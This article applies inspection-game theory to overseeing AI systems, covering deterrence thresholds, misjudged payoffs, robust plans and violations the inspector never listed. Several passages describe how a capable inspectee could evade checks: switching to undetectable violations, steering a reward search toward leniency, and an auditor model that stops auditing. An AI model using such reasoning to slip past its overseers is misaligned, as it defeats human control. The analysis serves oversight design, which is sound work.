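# Inspection games against AI systems: what happens when the inspector does not know the inspectee's payoffs, actions or abilities

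## What does an inspection game assume the inspector knows?

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party, the inspector, checks whether another party, the inspectee, keeps to a rule that the inspectee might gain by breaking. The inspector has limited resources and can check only some of the time, and the inspectee plans its violations with that in mind. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, use this planning to distinguish inspection games from quality control, where a machine fails at random, regardless of when the engineer checks it.

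The theory answers practical questions such as how often to inspect and whether a given rate of inspection is enough to make compliance the better choice. Those answers depend on the inspector knowing what the inspectee can do, what it wants and what it can foresee. An inspector can often make a fair estimate of these for a factory or a taxpayer, but all of them are in doubt for an AI system more capable than the people who check it.

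### Where the games came from

The first models date from the Cold War. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector should spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as tremors under a nuclear test ban, any of which could be a hidden explosion. Avenhaus and Krieger consider this probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. In 1966 Michael Maschler dropped the requirement that one side's gain be the other's loss, and let the inspector commit in advance to a randomized plan (von Stengel 2016, *Recursive Inspection Games*).

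*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the work on treaties into three phases. Until about 1968, it concerned the test ban and was mostly pure game theory. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then brought in statistics, because inspectors had to balance accounts of nuclear material using imperfect measurements. From 1985, the work widened to treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons. Researchers have also applied the same mathematics to tax audits, fare evasion, pollution and customs patrols against smugglers. However, Avenhaus and Krieger found no real application to customs patrols in the open literature. They suspect that some exist but are confidential.

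### The basic game and its threshold

Suppose that, on a single occasion, the inspectee can comply or violate and the inspector can inspect or not. The inspectee gets zero if it complies, gains g from an undetected violation, and incurs a penalty L for a detected one. Let g = 1 and L = 9. The inspector loses 1 whenever it inspects and 20 if a violation goes undetected. A violation does no harm if an inspection catches it.

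| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectee complies | inspectee 0, inspector −1 | inspectee 0, inspector 0 |
| Inspectee violates | inspectee −9, inspector −1 | inspectee 1, inspector −20 |

Let q be the inspection probability, the chance that the inspector inspects this occasion, and assume for now that an inspection always exposes a violation. An inspectee that violates gets away with it with probability 1 − q and gains g. With probability q it loses L. Its expected payoff from violating is therefore

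(1 − q)g − qL.

Complying pays 0, so complying is at least as good whenever (1 − q)g − qL ≤ 0. Collecting the terms in q gives g ≤ q(g + L), or

q ≥ g/(g + L).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold, the lowest inspection probability at which complying is at least as good for the inspectee as violating. With g = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 1/10, so the inspector has to inspect on 10 percent of occasions.

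An inspectee that cares only about its expected payoff switches abruptly from always violating to never violating at the threshold. At an inspection rate of 9 percent, the expected payoff of a violation is 0.91 − 0.81 = 0.10, and at 11 percent it is 0.89 − 0.99 = −0.10. An inspection rate just below the threshold therefore deters no violations.

Real inspections miss some violations. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that an inspection reveals a violation when there is one. The inspectee incurs the penalty only if an inspection takes place and detects the violation, which happens with probability qd. So qd replaces q throughout, and the threshold becomes g/(d(g + L)). If inspections catch half of all violations, the inspector in the example needs an inspection rate of 20 percent instead of 10. If they catch one in ten, the inspector has to inspect every time, and if they catch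 fewer than that, no inspection rate is enough to deter violations.

The detection probability can also differ between kinds of violation. Suppose the inspectee can break the rule in two ways, each with a gain of 1 if undetected and a penalty of 9 if caught, and that an inspection always catches the first but catches the second only a quarter of the time. An inspection rate of 10 percent deters the first violation. The second still has an expected payoff of 0.975 − 0.225 = 0.75, so the inspectee uses that one, and the inspector needs a rate of 40 percent to deter it.

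Inspections can also err by raising an alarm over an inspectee that complied. The example leaves out these false alarms, but Avenhaus and Krieger note that pushing the false-alarm rate towards zero generally pushes the rate of missed violations towards one.

### Moving at once, or announcing first

The two sides' choices depend on whether the inspectee learns q before it acts. Suppose first that they choose at the same time. Then no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspectee is sure to comply, the inspector stays away to save the cost of inspecting. But if the inspector is sure to stay away, the inspectee violates, which gives the inspector a reason to inspect, which gives the inspectee a reason to comply. Von Stengel finds the same cycle at each stage of a game with many periods. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, find it in a model of a polluting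 plant that gets one inspection in a fixed period. If the plant always began dumping waste at a set time, the inspector would come immediately afterwards, and the plant would then do better to start a little later.

Both sides therefore have to use a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Here that requires each side's probabilities to leave the other side indifferent between its two options. The inspector has to inspect 10 percent of the time, since violating and complying are then equally good for the inspectee. The inspectee has to violate with a probability v that makes inspecting and staying away equally bad for the inspector. The inspector loses 1 by inspecting, whatever the inspectee does, and an average of 20v by staying away, so v = 1/20, or 5 percent.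 In equilibrium the inspector loses an average of 1 per occasion, made up of 0.1 from inspections and 0.9 from uncaught violations.

Oddly, the calculation of v doesn't include the penalty L. If a legislature doubled L to 18, the inspector could cut inspections to 1 in 19, and the inspectee would still violate 5 percent of the time.

Now suppose the inspector announces the mixed strategy and has to stick to it before the inspectee responds. This is called inspector leadership, or Stackelberg commitment. At exactly 10 percent the inspectee is indifferent, but the only stable outcome is full compliance. If the inspector expected violations at 10 percent, it could announce 10.1 percent instead, which would make compliance strictly better for the inspectee and add almost nothing to the inspector's expected loss. Commitment reduces that loss from 1 to 0.1 even though the inspection rate hasn't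 changed.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, hold that inspector leadership leads to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove more generally that a player who can commit does at least as well as in the simultaneous game. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, regard leadership as a natural fit for inspection. An agency can publish its inspection rate, and outsiders can count its visits.

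### Five things the inspector takes as known

The 10 percent figure is only as good as the knowledge behind it. An inspector who relies on it takes five things as known.

1. The payoffs. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish technical parameters, such as detection probabilities and inspection costs, from political ones, by which they mean the inspectee's gains and losses. An inspector who takes a violation for granted and only wants to catch it early can manage with the technical parameters. Deterrence requires the political ones, because the threshold is built out of g and L.

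2. A complete action set. The action set is the list of things a player can do in the model. In the table above the inspectee's list has two entries. In Rothenstein and Zamir's model the plant picks a moment to start polluting, and that is all it can do. It cannot tamper with the test or pollute in a way that the test doesn't cover.

3. The detection probability of each violation. Rothenstein and Zamir treat their two error probabilities as "fixed and given". Avenhaus and Krieger also assume a final inspection that catches any remaining violation with certainty, and they admit that this is an idealization.

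4. The secrecy of the draw. The inspector can safely announce a rate of 10 percent. Announcing which occasions make up the 10 percent would be a disaster, because the inspectee would violate on all the others. Rothenstein and Zamir secure secrecy by having the two sides choose their times privately and independently.

5. How the inspectee reasons. It knows q, computes its expected payoffs correctly and takes the best option on its list. Under leadership it also resolves a tie in favour of compliance.

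For nuclear material, these assumptions had some physical support, because chemistry and engineering limit what the inspectee can do and the inspector could look up those limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies the Non-Proliferation Treaty, uses estimates of how long a state would need to turn each form of material into the metal parts of a bomb. Avenhaus and Krieger say these range from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. They think they need to defend a different assumption instead, that the inspectee knows how many inspections are coming. They suggest that a plant operator might read the number in the agreement or work it out by asking colleagues at other plants.

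### Predictions and guarantees

An equilibrium prediction is a forecast of what both sides will do if each knows the game and responds to the other as well as it can. A worst-case guarantee is a bound on the inspector's loss that holds whatever the inspectee does within stated limits. The two can differ greatly. In the running example, leadership at 10 percent has a predicted loss of 0.1. If the inspectee violates anyway, because its true gain is larger than the inspector thought or because it reasons badly, the inspector's expected loss is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.1. The 10 percent rate therefore guarantees only that the expected loss will be at most 18.1. An inspector who knew nothing about g, L or the inspectee's reasoning could guarantee a loss of at most 1 only by inspecting every time.

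In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, an equilibrium strategy for the inspector also has the best worst-case guarantee. Rothenstein and Zamir's game with a polluting plant is an example. The inspector's loss is the time that pollution goes undetected in a period of length 1, which ends with a perfect inspection. The inspector also has one earlier inspection, which the plant doesn't notice. If that inspection is perfect too, the best plan is to draw its time s at random with density 1/(1 − s) between 0 and 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The expected undetected time is then at most 1/e, about 37 percent of the period, whenever the plant starts polluting. If the earlier inspection detects pollution with probability d and gives no false alarms, Rothenstein and Zamir's formula for this bound reduces to e^(−d), which is about 61 percent when d is one half.

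That bound doesn't depend on what the plant stands to gain or on how well its manager reasons, so it is much more robust than the 10 percent threshold. It still depends on everything else in the list, and it fails if d is wrong, the plant learns the inspection time, or the plant can pollute in a way that the final inspection also misses.

### The same assumptions in recent work

Models from 2026 that deal with AI largely keep these assumptions. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, study an auditor who checks whether a company has honoured requests to delete personal data from a trained AI model. Deleting the stored records isn't enough, since the model still carries their influence, and retraining from scratch is too expensive for a large model. The company uses machine unlearning instead, a set of techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a finished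 model. Unlearning makes the model less accurate, which gives the company a reason to do it badly. (The company is the inspectee here; in test-and-deploy games the AI system itself takes that role.)

The company chooses a number ε, where 0 means complete removal and larger values mean sloppier work. The auditor chooses a number of tests, m, and treats a single failed test as proof of non-compliance. In the main version of the model, the detection probability is 1 − e^(−mε), so sloppier unlearning is more likely to be detected. With ten tests, the auditor catches a company at ε = 0.1 about 63 percent of the time and a company at ε = 0.5 more than 99 percent of the time.

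Lin and colleagues state that the auditor has complete information. The auditor knows what share of the data users have asked the company to delete, and knows a constant, G, that determines how much accuracy this particular model loses through unlearning. They expect regulators to get these figures from the model registries of the EU's AI Act and from investigative powers under European data-protection law. Their own experiment suggests this is optimistic, because even for a handwritten-digit classifier with 7,850 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, they had to calibrate G, at 2,000, to fit the measured losses. They concede that the quantities behind G are hard to obtain directly in practice. They also give the auditor the most powerful test that the theory permits and treat repeated tests as independent, while acknowledging that tests on the same model may make correlated errors.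 They leave for later work the question of how an auditor might learn the parameters over repeated audits.

They also compare both orders of play. Announcing the number of tests always raises the auditor's overall payoff, as expected for a leader, but it doesn't always improve compliance. An auditor who cares enough about fine revenue and saved costs will announce fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company then unlearns less thoroughly. Leadership produces full compliance, as in the running example, only if the inspector wants compliance more than fines.

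*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) considers people who may misstate their circumstances to obtain a benefit or a loan, a setting in which AI might pick out claims for human auditors to check. The agency commits in advance to an audit probability for each kind of claim. Where the claimants have several possible equilibria, the paper judges the agency's policy by the one that is worst for the agency, which is a more careful treatment of inspectees' behavior than most papers give. It also supplies a learning algorithm for an agency that doesn't know how many claimants of each type there are. But the model still assumes that the agency knows every payment and penalty, that claimants choose their best option, and that an audit reveals any false claim.

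Their smallest example has two types of claimant in equal numbers. A low-type claimant receives 1 for an honest claim and 2 for a false one, and pays a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes the lie. Compared with honesty, lying gains the claimant 1 without an audit and loses 3 with one, so the threshold formula gives an audit rate of 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent, which is exactly where behaviour changes in their model. Just above 25 percent, everyone is honest and the agency's utility is close to 1.875. At exactly 25 percent, the low types are indifferent, and in the worst equilibrium they all lie, which leaves the agency with 0.25. An agency that can't count on indifferent claimants being honest should therefore audit slightly more than the threshold.

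Such a small margin does not protect against a wrong detection probability. Das and colleagues list "noisy or partial verification" among the problems they leave open. In their example, everyone is honest at an audit rate of 30 percent, and the agency's utility is 1.85. If audits exposed only half of all false claims, the audit rate needed to keep claimants honest would double to 50 percent. At 30 percent, every low-type claimant would then lie, and the agency's utility would drop to zero.

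## How much does it matter if the inspector is wrong about the inspectee's payoffs?

An inspector who misjudges the inspectee's gains and losses can do as badly as one who overrates its own tests. In the running example, the inspector believes that g = 1 and L = 9, so it inspects 10 percent of occasions. If the true gain is 1.1, the threshold is 1.1/10.1, or 10.9 percent, so a rate of 10 percent is too low. A violation then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.09, so the inspectee switches from full compliance to violating every time. The inspector's expected loss rises from 0.1 to 18.1 per occasion.

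An inspector loses much less by overestimating the gain than by underestimating it. An inspector who believes the gain is 2, twice its true value, inspects at a rate of 2/11, or 18.2 percent. The inspectee complies, and the inspector loses 0.18 per occasion instead of 0.1.

The inspector should therefore aim well above its best guess. Say it thinks the gain could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, all values equally likely. A rate of 10 percent deters the inspectee only if the gain is 1 or less, which is an even bet, so the inspector's expected loss is 9.1. Inspecting at 1.5/10.5, or 14.3 percent, deters even the highest gain in the range and reduces the expected loss to 0.14. Stopping slightly short of that is a false economy. At 14 percent there is still a 3.5 percent chance that the gain is too high for the inspection rate, and that small chance raises the expected loss to 0.74. (All this assumes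 that a missed violation is far worse than an inspection, here by 20 to 1. If the two cost about the same, the inspector could afford to gamble.)

### A bound on one ratio

The inspector doesn't need to know g and L separately. Dividing the top and bottom of the threshold by L gives

g/(g + L) = (g/L)/(1 + g/L),

which depends only on the ratio g/L and rises with it. If the inspector knows that this ratio is at most R, an inspection rate of R/(1 + R) is enough. With R = 1/9 the rate is the familiar 10 percent. With R = 1, where the gain might be as large as the penalty, it is 50 percent, and with R = 9 it is 90 percent. As the penalty goes to zero, R grows without limit and the inspector ends up inspecting every time.

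Imperfect inspections make this worse. If an inspection detects a violation with probability d, the required inspection rate is R/(d(1 + R)), which is possible only if R is at most d/(1 − d). When inspections miss half of all violations, no inspection rate deters an inspectee whose gain exceeds its penalty.

Weak penalties are a concern in human inspection too. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) cites a model by Haphuriwat and colleagues in which the inspector probably has to inspect everything unless it can retaliate heavily. Partial inspection could deter violations in theory but may not in practice.

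Deutsch and colleagues' own model has one inspectee and several sites. The inspector divides a limited budget among the sites, and the inspectee can commit at most one violation. Each site has its own threshold, a ratio of the same kind as g/(g + L). If the budget is smaller than the sum of these thresholds, the inspectee is certain to violate somewhere in equilibrium, assuming no cap on how much of the budget can go to one site.

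Both sides know every ratio in that model. If the inspector has to estimate the ratios instead, the inspectee can pick a site where the estimate is too low. Suppose there are ten sites, and each estimate independently has a 10 percent chance of being too low. The chance that at least one is too low is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

### Preparing for a range of payoffs

*Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (Loizou, 2015) describes two standard ways to model payoffs that a player doesn't know. In the 1960s John Harsanyi treated the unknown payoffs as random draws from a probability distribution that all the players know. The calculation above, with gains between 0.5 and 1.5, is a simple case of this. In 2006 Aghassi and Bertsimas proposed a model that needs only a set containing the true payoffs, and each player prepares for the worst case in that set.

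Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, apply this worst-case approach to leader-follower games. The leader knows only an interval for each of the follower's payoffs, and it chooses the plan that gives it the best result when the follower's true payoffs are the most damaging ones in those intervals. In the basic inspection game, this amounts to the rule for R. If the gain is between 0.8 and 1.2 and the penalty is between 6 and 12, the worst ratio is 1.2/6 = 0.2, and the inspector should inspect at a rate of 0.2/1.2, or 16.7 percent.

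Larger games are harder, because the leader often can't make any one action the follower's best choice for all payoffs in the intervals. Kroer and colleagues find the actions that could be best for some payoffs in the intervals, then assume the follower takes whichever is worst for the leader.

They tested the method on a pursuit game. The leader moves two patrols around a network while the follower tries to reach one of three exits, which are worth 5, 10 and 3 to the follower. A capture is worth 1 to the leader. They computed plans for several interval sizes, then changed the exits' values and let the follower respond.

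| Size of the intervals the leader planned for | Leader's expected payoff if the original exit values are right | Worst payoff, errors up to 1 | Worst payoff, errors up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.842 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 0.758 | 0.616 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 40 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A leader that ignored the uncertainty lost almost half of its expected payoff when the exit values were off by at most 1. Planning for intervals of size 4 gave up about a fifth of the expected payoff but was robust to every error tested. Planning for intervals of size 2, however, did worse against large errors than ignoring the uncertainty. A very wide interval is safe but gives up a lot of payoff, as the last row shows. The method does not help the leader choose the width.

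### When several inspectors share the work

A single inspector can protect itself against a small error by inspecting slightly more. This stops working when several inspectors have different priorities, as Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) show in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*. In their games, several defenders guard a set of targets and an attacker chooses which one to attack. A tiny change in the attacker's payoffs can sharply change both the equilibrium and what each defender gets from it.

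The trouble comes from ties between targets. In equilibrium, the attacker usually finds several targets equally attractive, because otherwise the defenders could move guards from the overprotected targets to the one it prefers. A single defender can break the tie by slightly reducing protection at the target it would rather see attacked, but several defenders may disagree about which target that should be. Earlier models avoided this problem by assuming that each defender expects the attacker to choose the target worst for that defender, so different defenders expect different attacks. The tie exists only when the attacker's payoffs are exactly equal, so any small error about them removes it and the defenders' payoffs change abruptly.

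Even a lone defender can do badly if it relies on the attacker to break ties in its favor. In one of their examples, there are two targets and the defender has enough guards to protect both completely. When both are protected, the defender gets 3 if the attacker chooses the first target and 1 if it chooses the second. The attacker is indifferent, so the usual convention assumes it chooses the first, which the defender prefers. If the attacker instead values the second target slightly more, the defender's payoff falls from 3 to 1. The defender could have had almost 3 by protecting the first target slightly less, which would have given the attacker a reason to choose it.

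Preparing for the worst case doesn't help much when there are several defenders, because the worst case for one may be a good case for another. Instead of assuming that the attacker always takes its exact best option, Mutzari and colleagues assume that it chooses at random, with probabilities that change smoothly with its payoffs and are very low for clearly inferior targets. Approximate equilibria then exist that survive small errors, and the damage from an error is at most proportional to its size. This is reassuring only if the attacker does behave this way. A very capable inspectee that calculates its payoffs precisely would be closer to an attacker that always takes its best option.

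### Plans that ignore what the inspectee wants

The inspector can also leave the inspectee's payoffs out of the calculation and minimize its own worst loss over the actions on the inspectee's list. Von Stengel gives a formula for a single occasion. Let A and B be the inspector's payoffs from inspecting when the inspectee complies and when it violates, and let C and D be its payoffs from staying away in the same two cases. If B is at least as high as A, the best worst-case plan is to inspect with probability

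(C − D)/(B − A + C − D).

This formula uses only the inspector's own payoffs. In the running example, A = B = −1, C = 0 and D = −20, so the probability is 20/20 = 1, which is again the plan of inspecting every time.

The plan is less extreme when inspections are scarce. Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over two periods, and an inspectee can violate once. The inspector loses 1 if it misses a violation and 1/2 if it catches one. Let p be the probability that the inspector inspects in the first period. If the inspectee violates in the first period, the expected loss is p/2 + (1 − p). If it violates in the second, the expected loss is p + (1 − p)/2. These are equal at p = 1/2, so the inspector can guarantee an expected loss of at most 0.75 by tossing a coin to decide when to inspect.

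Knowing more about the inspectee's payoffs improves on this, but only while the knowledge is correct.

| What the inspector believes | Chance of inspecting first period | Expected loss if right | Worst expected loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the inspectee's payoffs | 1/2 | at most 0.75 | does not apply |
| The inspectee would rather comply than be caught | 2/3 | at most 0.67 | 0.83 |
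| The penalty is at least as large as the gain | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

The last row assumes that the inspector commits to its plan. If the penalty is even slightly smaller than the gain, the inspectee violates in the first period and the loss jumps to 0.83. The coin toss avoids that jump, but its guarantee of 0.75 is more than twice what a well-informed inspector would expect to lose. The guarantee also covers only the violations the inspector has thought to list.

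### A schedule that ignores the number and value of violations

Another of von Stengel's results requires much less knowledge than the basic threshold does. The game has n periods and m inspections. The inspectee can violate at most once per period and plans up to k violations, each with its own reward. One motivating case is the theft of nuclear material in stages, where the last theft is the most valuable because it completes a bomb. The inspectee sees each inspection. The inspector learns of a violation only if it inspects at the time, and detection ends the game. The inspectee then keeps its earlier gains but incurs a penalty of b times the reward it was trying to get.

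Define

s(n, m) = the sum, for i from 0 to m, of (n choose i) × b^(m−i),

where "n choose i" is the number of ways of picking i periods out of n. As long as the inspector has at least one inspection left but fewer inspections than periods, its equilibrium probability of inspecting now is

s(n−1, m−1)/s(n, m).

Neither k nor the rewards appear in this formula.

With three periods, one inspection and b = 1, the penalty equals the reward. Then s(3, 1) = 1 + 3 = 4 and s(2, 0) = 1, so the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/4. If it doesn't, two periods remain. Since s(2, 1) = 3 and s(1, 0) = 1, it inspects in the second with probability 1/3. If it still hasn't inspected, it certainly inspects in the third. Before the game starts, the chances of an inspection in the first, second and third periods are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

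Suppose the inspectee plans a single violation worth 1. Violating at once has an expected payoff of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. Waiting until the inspection is over and then violating safely, which is possible if the inspection comes in the first or second period, also has an expected payoff of 1/2. Now suppose the inspectee plans two violations, the first worth 1 and the second worth 5. Waiting is worth 6 if the inspection comes in the first period, which leaves time for both, and 1 if it comes in the second, for an expected payoff of 7/4. Violating at once also has an expected payoff of 7/4, so the same inspection schedule makes both inspectees indifferent between violating at once and waiting.

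This matters because the inspector can't tell how many violations it has already missed, so it couldn't follow a schedule that depended on that number. Dresher had solved the cases of one violation and of as many violations as possible, but hadn't worked out the inspection probabilities. Von Stengel remarks that if Dresher had, he would most likely have noticed that they were the same in both cases.

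The inspector knows the right schedule but not how much harm to expect, because the rewards still affect what it loses. If it announces the schedule in advance, the inspectee complies only while an inspection remains, then violates as often as it planned to. If the inspector loses as much from each successful violation as the inspectee gains, the inspector's expected loss is 1/2 in the first case above and 7/4 in the second.

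This works exactly when every penalty is the same multiple, b, of the reward at stake. Von Stengel's Theorem 2 shows that the inspection probability is then, and only then, independent of the number of violations still planned. With two periods and one inspection left, the right probability is 1/(2 + f/r), where r is the reward for the next violation and f the penalty. If the penalty is always 1, the inspector should inspect with probability 1/3 when the next violation is worth 1, and with probability 5/11 when it is worth 5. An inspector who doesn't know which violation comes next doesn't know which probability to use. If the inspector used 1/3, an inspectee with 5 at stake would expect 3 from violating immediately and only 1.67 from waiting.

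A fine set at a multiple of the illegal profit meets this condition. Switching off an AI system probably doesn't, because the penalty would be the same for a small violation as for a large one.

The inspector still has to know b. If it doesn't, it can plan for b = 0, where being caught ends the game but carries no further penalty. The formula then reduces to m/n, so every set of m periods is equally likely to be the one inspected. If the true penalty is higher, the inspectee still complies while inspections remain. In the example with three periods and one violation worth 1, planning for b = 0 raises the inspector's expected loss from 1/2 to 2/3.

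### What counts as an AI system's payoffs

For a factory owner, g and L are mostly money. Developers know an AI system's training reward exactly, because they set it, but that doesn't tell them the system's g and L. The reward is a score for the system's behavior, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The trained system need not pursue the reward itself. Developers also can't tell from the scores what it would gain from a violation after training, when nobody is scoring it, and some systems may be indifferent to a penalty.

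Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* by applying the inspection game to training. One language model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides whether to challenge each answer. The researchers say a model has an incentive for a behavior only if the training signal makes that behavior more likely, so they don't have to assume that the model thinks about rewards.

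In their basic model, the solver receives a reward r_A unless an audit finds its answer misaligned, in which case it receives the lower reward r_M. It also has an extra gain, Ω, from giving a misaligned answer. This represents habits from ordinary training, which can favor a plausible wrong answer over an admission of ignorance. The solver is indifferent when the auditor audits with probability

Ω/(r_A − r_M).

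This is the deterrence threshold again, with Ω as the gain and the gap between the two rewards as g + L. The designers choose the gap, but they have to guess Ω, which can also change during training. With a gap of 2, they need an audit rate of 10 percent if Ω is 0.2 and 20 percent if it is 0.4. As in the basic game, a larger gap lowers the audit rate but not the equilibrium rate of misaligned answers.

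### Searching for rewards that work

Agarwal and colleagues treat the models' response to rewards as a black box. They try different sets of rewards and record the results, without trying to estimate Ω. This also deals with the problem that two models in training don't generally settle at the equilibrium, even if the designers calculate it correctly.

The main experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, as solver and auditor. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor then wrote a one-line test meant to fail if the program had a bug, or abstained. The designers scored each outcome by how much they valued it: 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a wrong program that it caught, 0.1 for an abstention by the solver, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong program that the auditor missed.

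In each of 80 rounds, a controller picked one of eight sets of rewards, trained the solver and then the auditor with it, and measured the average score on problems outside the training data. It favored sets that had scored well recently but kept trying the others. For comparison, the researchers trained one pair of models with a fixed default set of rewards, another pair with simple right-or-wrong rewards, and a solver without an auditor.

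With the controller, the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent. The three comparison runs ended between 59.8 and 62.2 percent. On 400 programming problems from a separate set, LiveCodeBench, the share was 56.75 percent, against 84 percent for the pair with right-or-wrong rewards.

Much of this improvement came from declining to answer. When the researchers forced the trained solver to attempt every validation problem, 58 percent of its programs failed. The abstentions were well chosen, since it failed on 86 percent of the problems it would have declined. But the same balance between answering and abstaining didn't suit LiveCodeBench, where the solver abstained so often that it solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained on right-or-wrong rewards. It also scored lower by the designers' own measure than that solver, the untrained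 model and the solver trained alone.

The run with the default rewards failed as the theory would lead one to expect. By round 46, the auditor was abstaining 99.7 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver improved and left the auditor with too little reason to check. That can't be the full explanation, because about 60 percent of the solver's samples on the held-out problems were still wrong programs at the end. The default rewards also made abstaining safe, since the auditor lost 2 points for an invalid test and nothing for abstaining on a faulty program.

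It is less clear why the controller succeeded. Its final estimates for the eight sets of rewards were almost identical, from 0.260 to 0.278, and the default set, which did badly when held fixed, ranked third. So the controller did not identify one correct set of payoffs. Changing the rewards may have helped more than choosing them well, and a run that switched sets at random would have helped test this. Each method had only one training run, so luck could account for some of the differences.

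The search requires a reliable way to recognize violations, but not knowledge of Ω. Here the researchers could check for violations by running each program against known tests. An inspectee that understood the search might also act to steer it towards lenient rewards.

For tasks without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose, but haven't tried, sending a judge every answer that the auditor flags, along with a random share of the rest. The auditor then can't completely hide errors by staying silent. But random review doesn't guarantee deterrence, which still depends on Ω. Suppose the auditor flags nothing, the reward gap is 2 and Ω is 0.2. With a perfect judge, reviewing 10 percent of answers is just enough. If the judge instead rejects 80 percent of the wrong answers it sees and 20 percent of the right ones, a reviewed answer is only 60 percentage points more likely to be penalized if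 it is wrong, and the required rate rises to 0.2/(0.6 × 2), or 16.7 percent. With this judge, even reviewing every answer isn't enough if Ω is above 1.2.

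## What happens when the inspectee has a violation the inspector has not thought of?

So far the inspector has known every way to break the rule, even when it misjudged the inspectee's gain. Now suppose the inspectee has a second violation, B, that the inspector doesn't know exists. B is an unmodelled action, meaning an action available to the inspectee but missing from the inspector's list. The original violation, A, has a gain of 1 and a detection probability of 1. B has a gain of g_B and a detection probability of d_B. The penalty for either is L = 9.

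As with any violation that inspections can miss, complying is at least as good as B when

qd_B ≥ g_B/(g_B + L).

The inspectee complies only if a condition of this form holds for every violation it could commit. An inspector who has never thought of violation B will meet B's condition only by luck.

Inspectors can't find some violations even by luck. An auditor who checks a company's books for false entries, for example, won't find a bribe that nobody recorded. In a case like this d_B is zero, and B yields g_B even if the inspector inspects every time. Raising the penalty makes no difference, because the inspectee never incurs it.

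### More inspection can push the inspectee towards B

Let g_B be 0.2 and d_B be zero. At an inspection rate of q, violation A has an expected payoff of 1 − 10q, while B's is always 0.2. The inspectee therefore prefers A at rates below 8 percent and B at rates above. If the inspector raises the rate from 7 to 10 percent, the inspectee switches from A to B, but the inspector believes that the inspectee now complies. Criminologists call this kind of switch displacement.

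The inspector may be better or worse off after the switch, depending on how much harm B does. At 7 percent, with the inspectee using A, the expected loss is 0.07 + 0.93 × 20 = 18.67 per occasion. At 10 percent, with the inspectee using B, it is 0.1 plus the harm from B. If B does 2 units of harm, the extra inspections reduce the loss to 2.1. If B is as harmful as A, the loss rises to 20.1, and if B does 100 units of harm, it rises to 100.1.

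The inspection records look the same in all these cases. At 10 percent, inspections never find a violation, which is also what the inspector would see if the inspectee always complied.

### Noticing what nobody listed

The inspector is in a much better position if it has catch-all detection, meaning that its inspections sometimes reveal violations it wasn't looking for. With a gain of 0.2 and a penalty of 9, deterring B requires qd_B to be at least 0.2/9.2, or 2.2 percent. If the inspector already inspects 10 percent of occasions, a 22 percent chance of noticing B is enough, even though nobody listed B or knows how it works.

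The chance of noticing B has to be higher when the inspectee has more to gain from it:

| Gain from the unlisted violation | Chance of noticing needed at a 10% inspection rate | At a 50% rate | At a 100% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 11% | 5% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | impossible | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | impossible | 100% | 50% |

Catch-all detection therefore works well when the temptation to violate is small, but when it is large, the inspector needs both to inspect often and to have a good chance of noticing something odd.

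One way to get that chance is to check results instead of methods. A shopkeeper who counts the stock will notice a theft without knowing how the thief got in. But the inspector can't easily tell whether the chance is really 22 percent. It can plant examples of a listed violation and count how many its inspections find. To test for unlisted violations, the best it can do is ask outsiders to invent some and keep them secret from the inspection team. The resulting figure covers only the kinds of violation the outsiders could invent, and a more capable inspectee may have others.

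The inspectee can also choose among its unlisted violations. Suppose it has ten, each with a gain of 0.2, and the inspector's chance of noticing each one is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 100 percent. On average the inspector would notice half of them, more than twice the roughly 22 percent needed to deter a violation. But the inspectee needs only one violation below that level. The probability that all ten are above it is 0.783^10, or about 9 percent. With 20 unlisted violations, the probability is below 1 percent.

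### No limit on the loss

When A was the only violation, inspecting every time guaranteed a loss of at most 1 per occasion. That guarantee fails once B exists. Let h_B be the harm that B does if the inspector misses it. When the inspectee uses B, the inspector's expected loss is

q + (1 − qd_B)h_B.

If d_B is zero and the inspector always inspects, the loss is 1 + h_B. The inspector's model doesn't include B, so it places no limit on h_B. Whatever maximum loss the inspector names, a sufficiently harmful B would exceed it.

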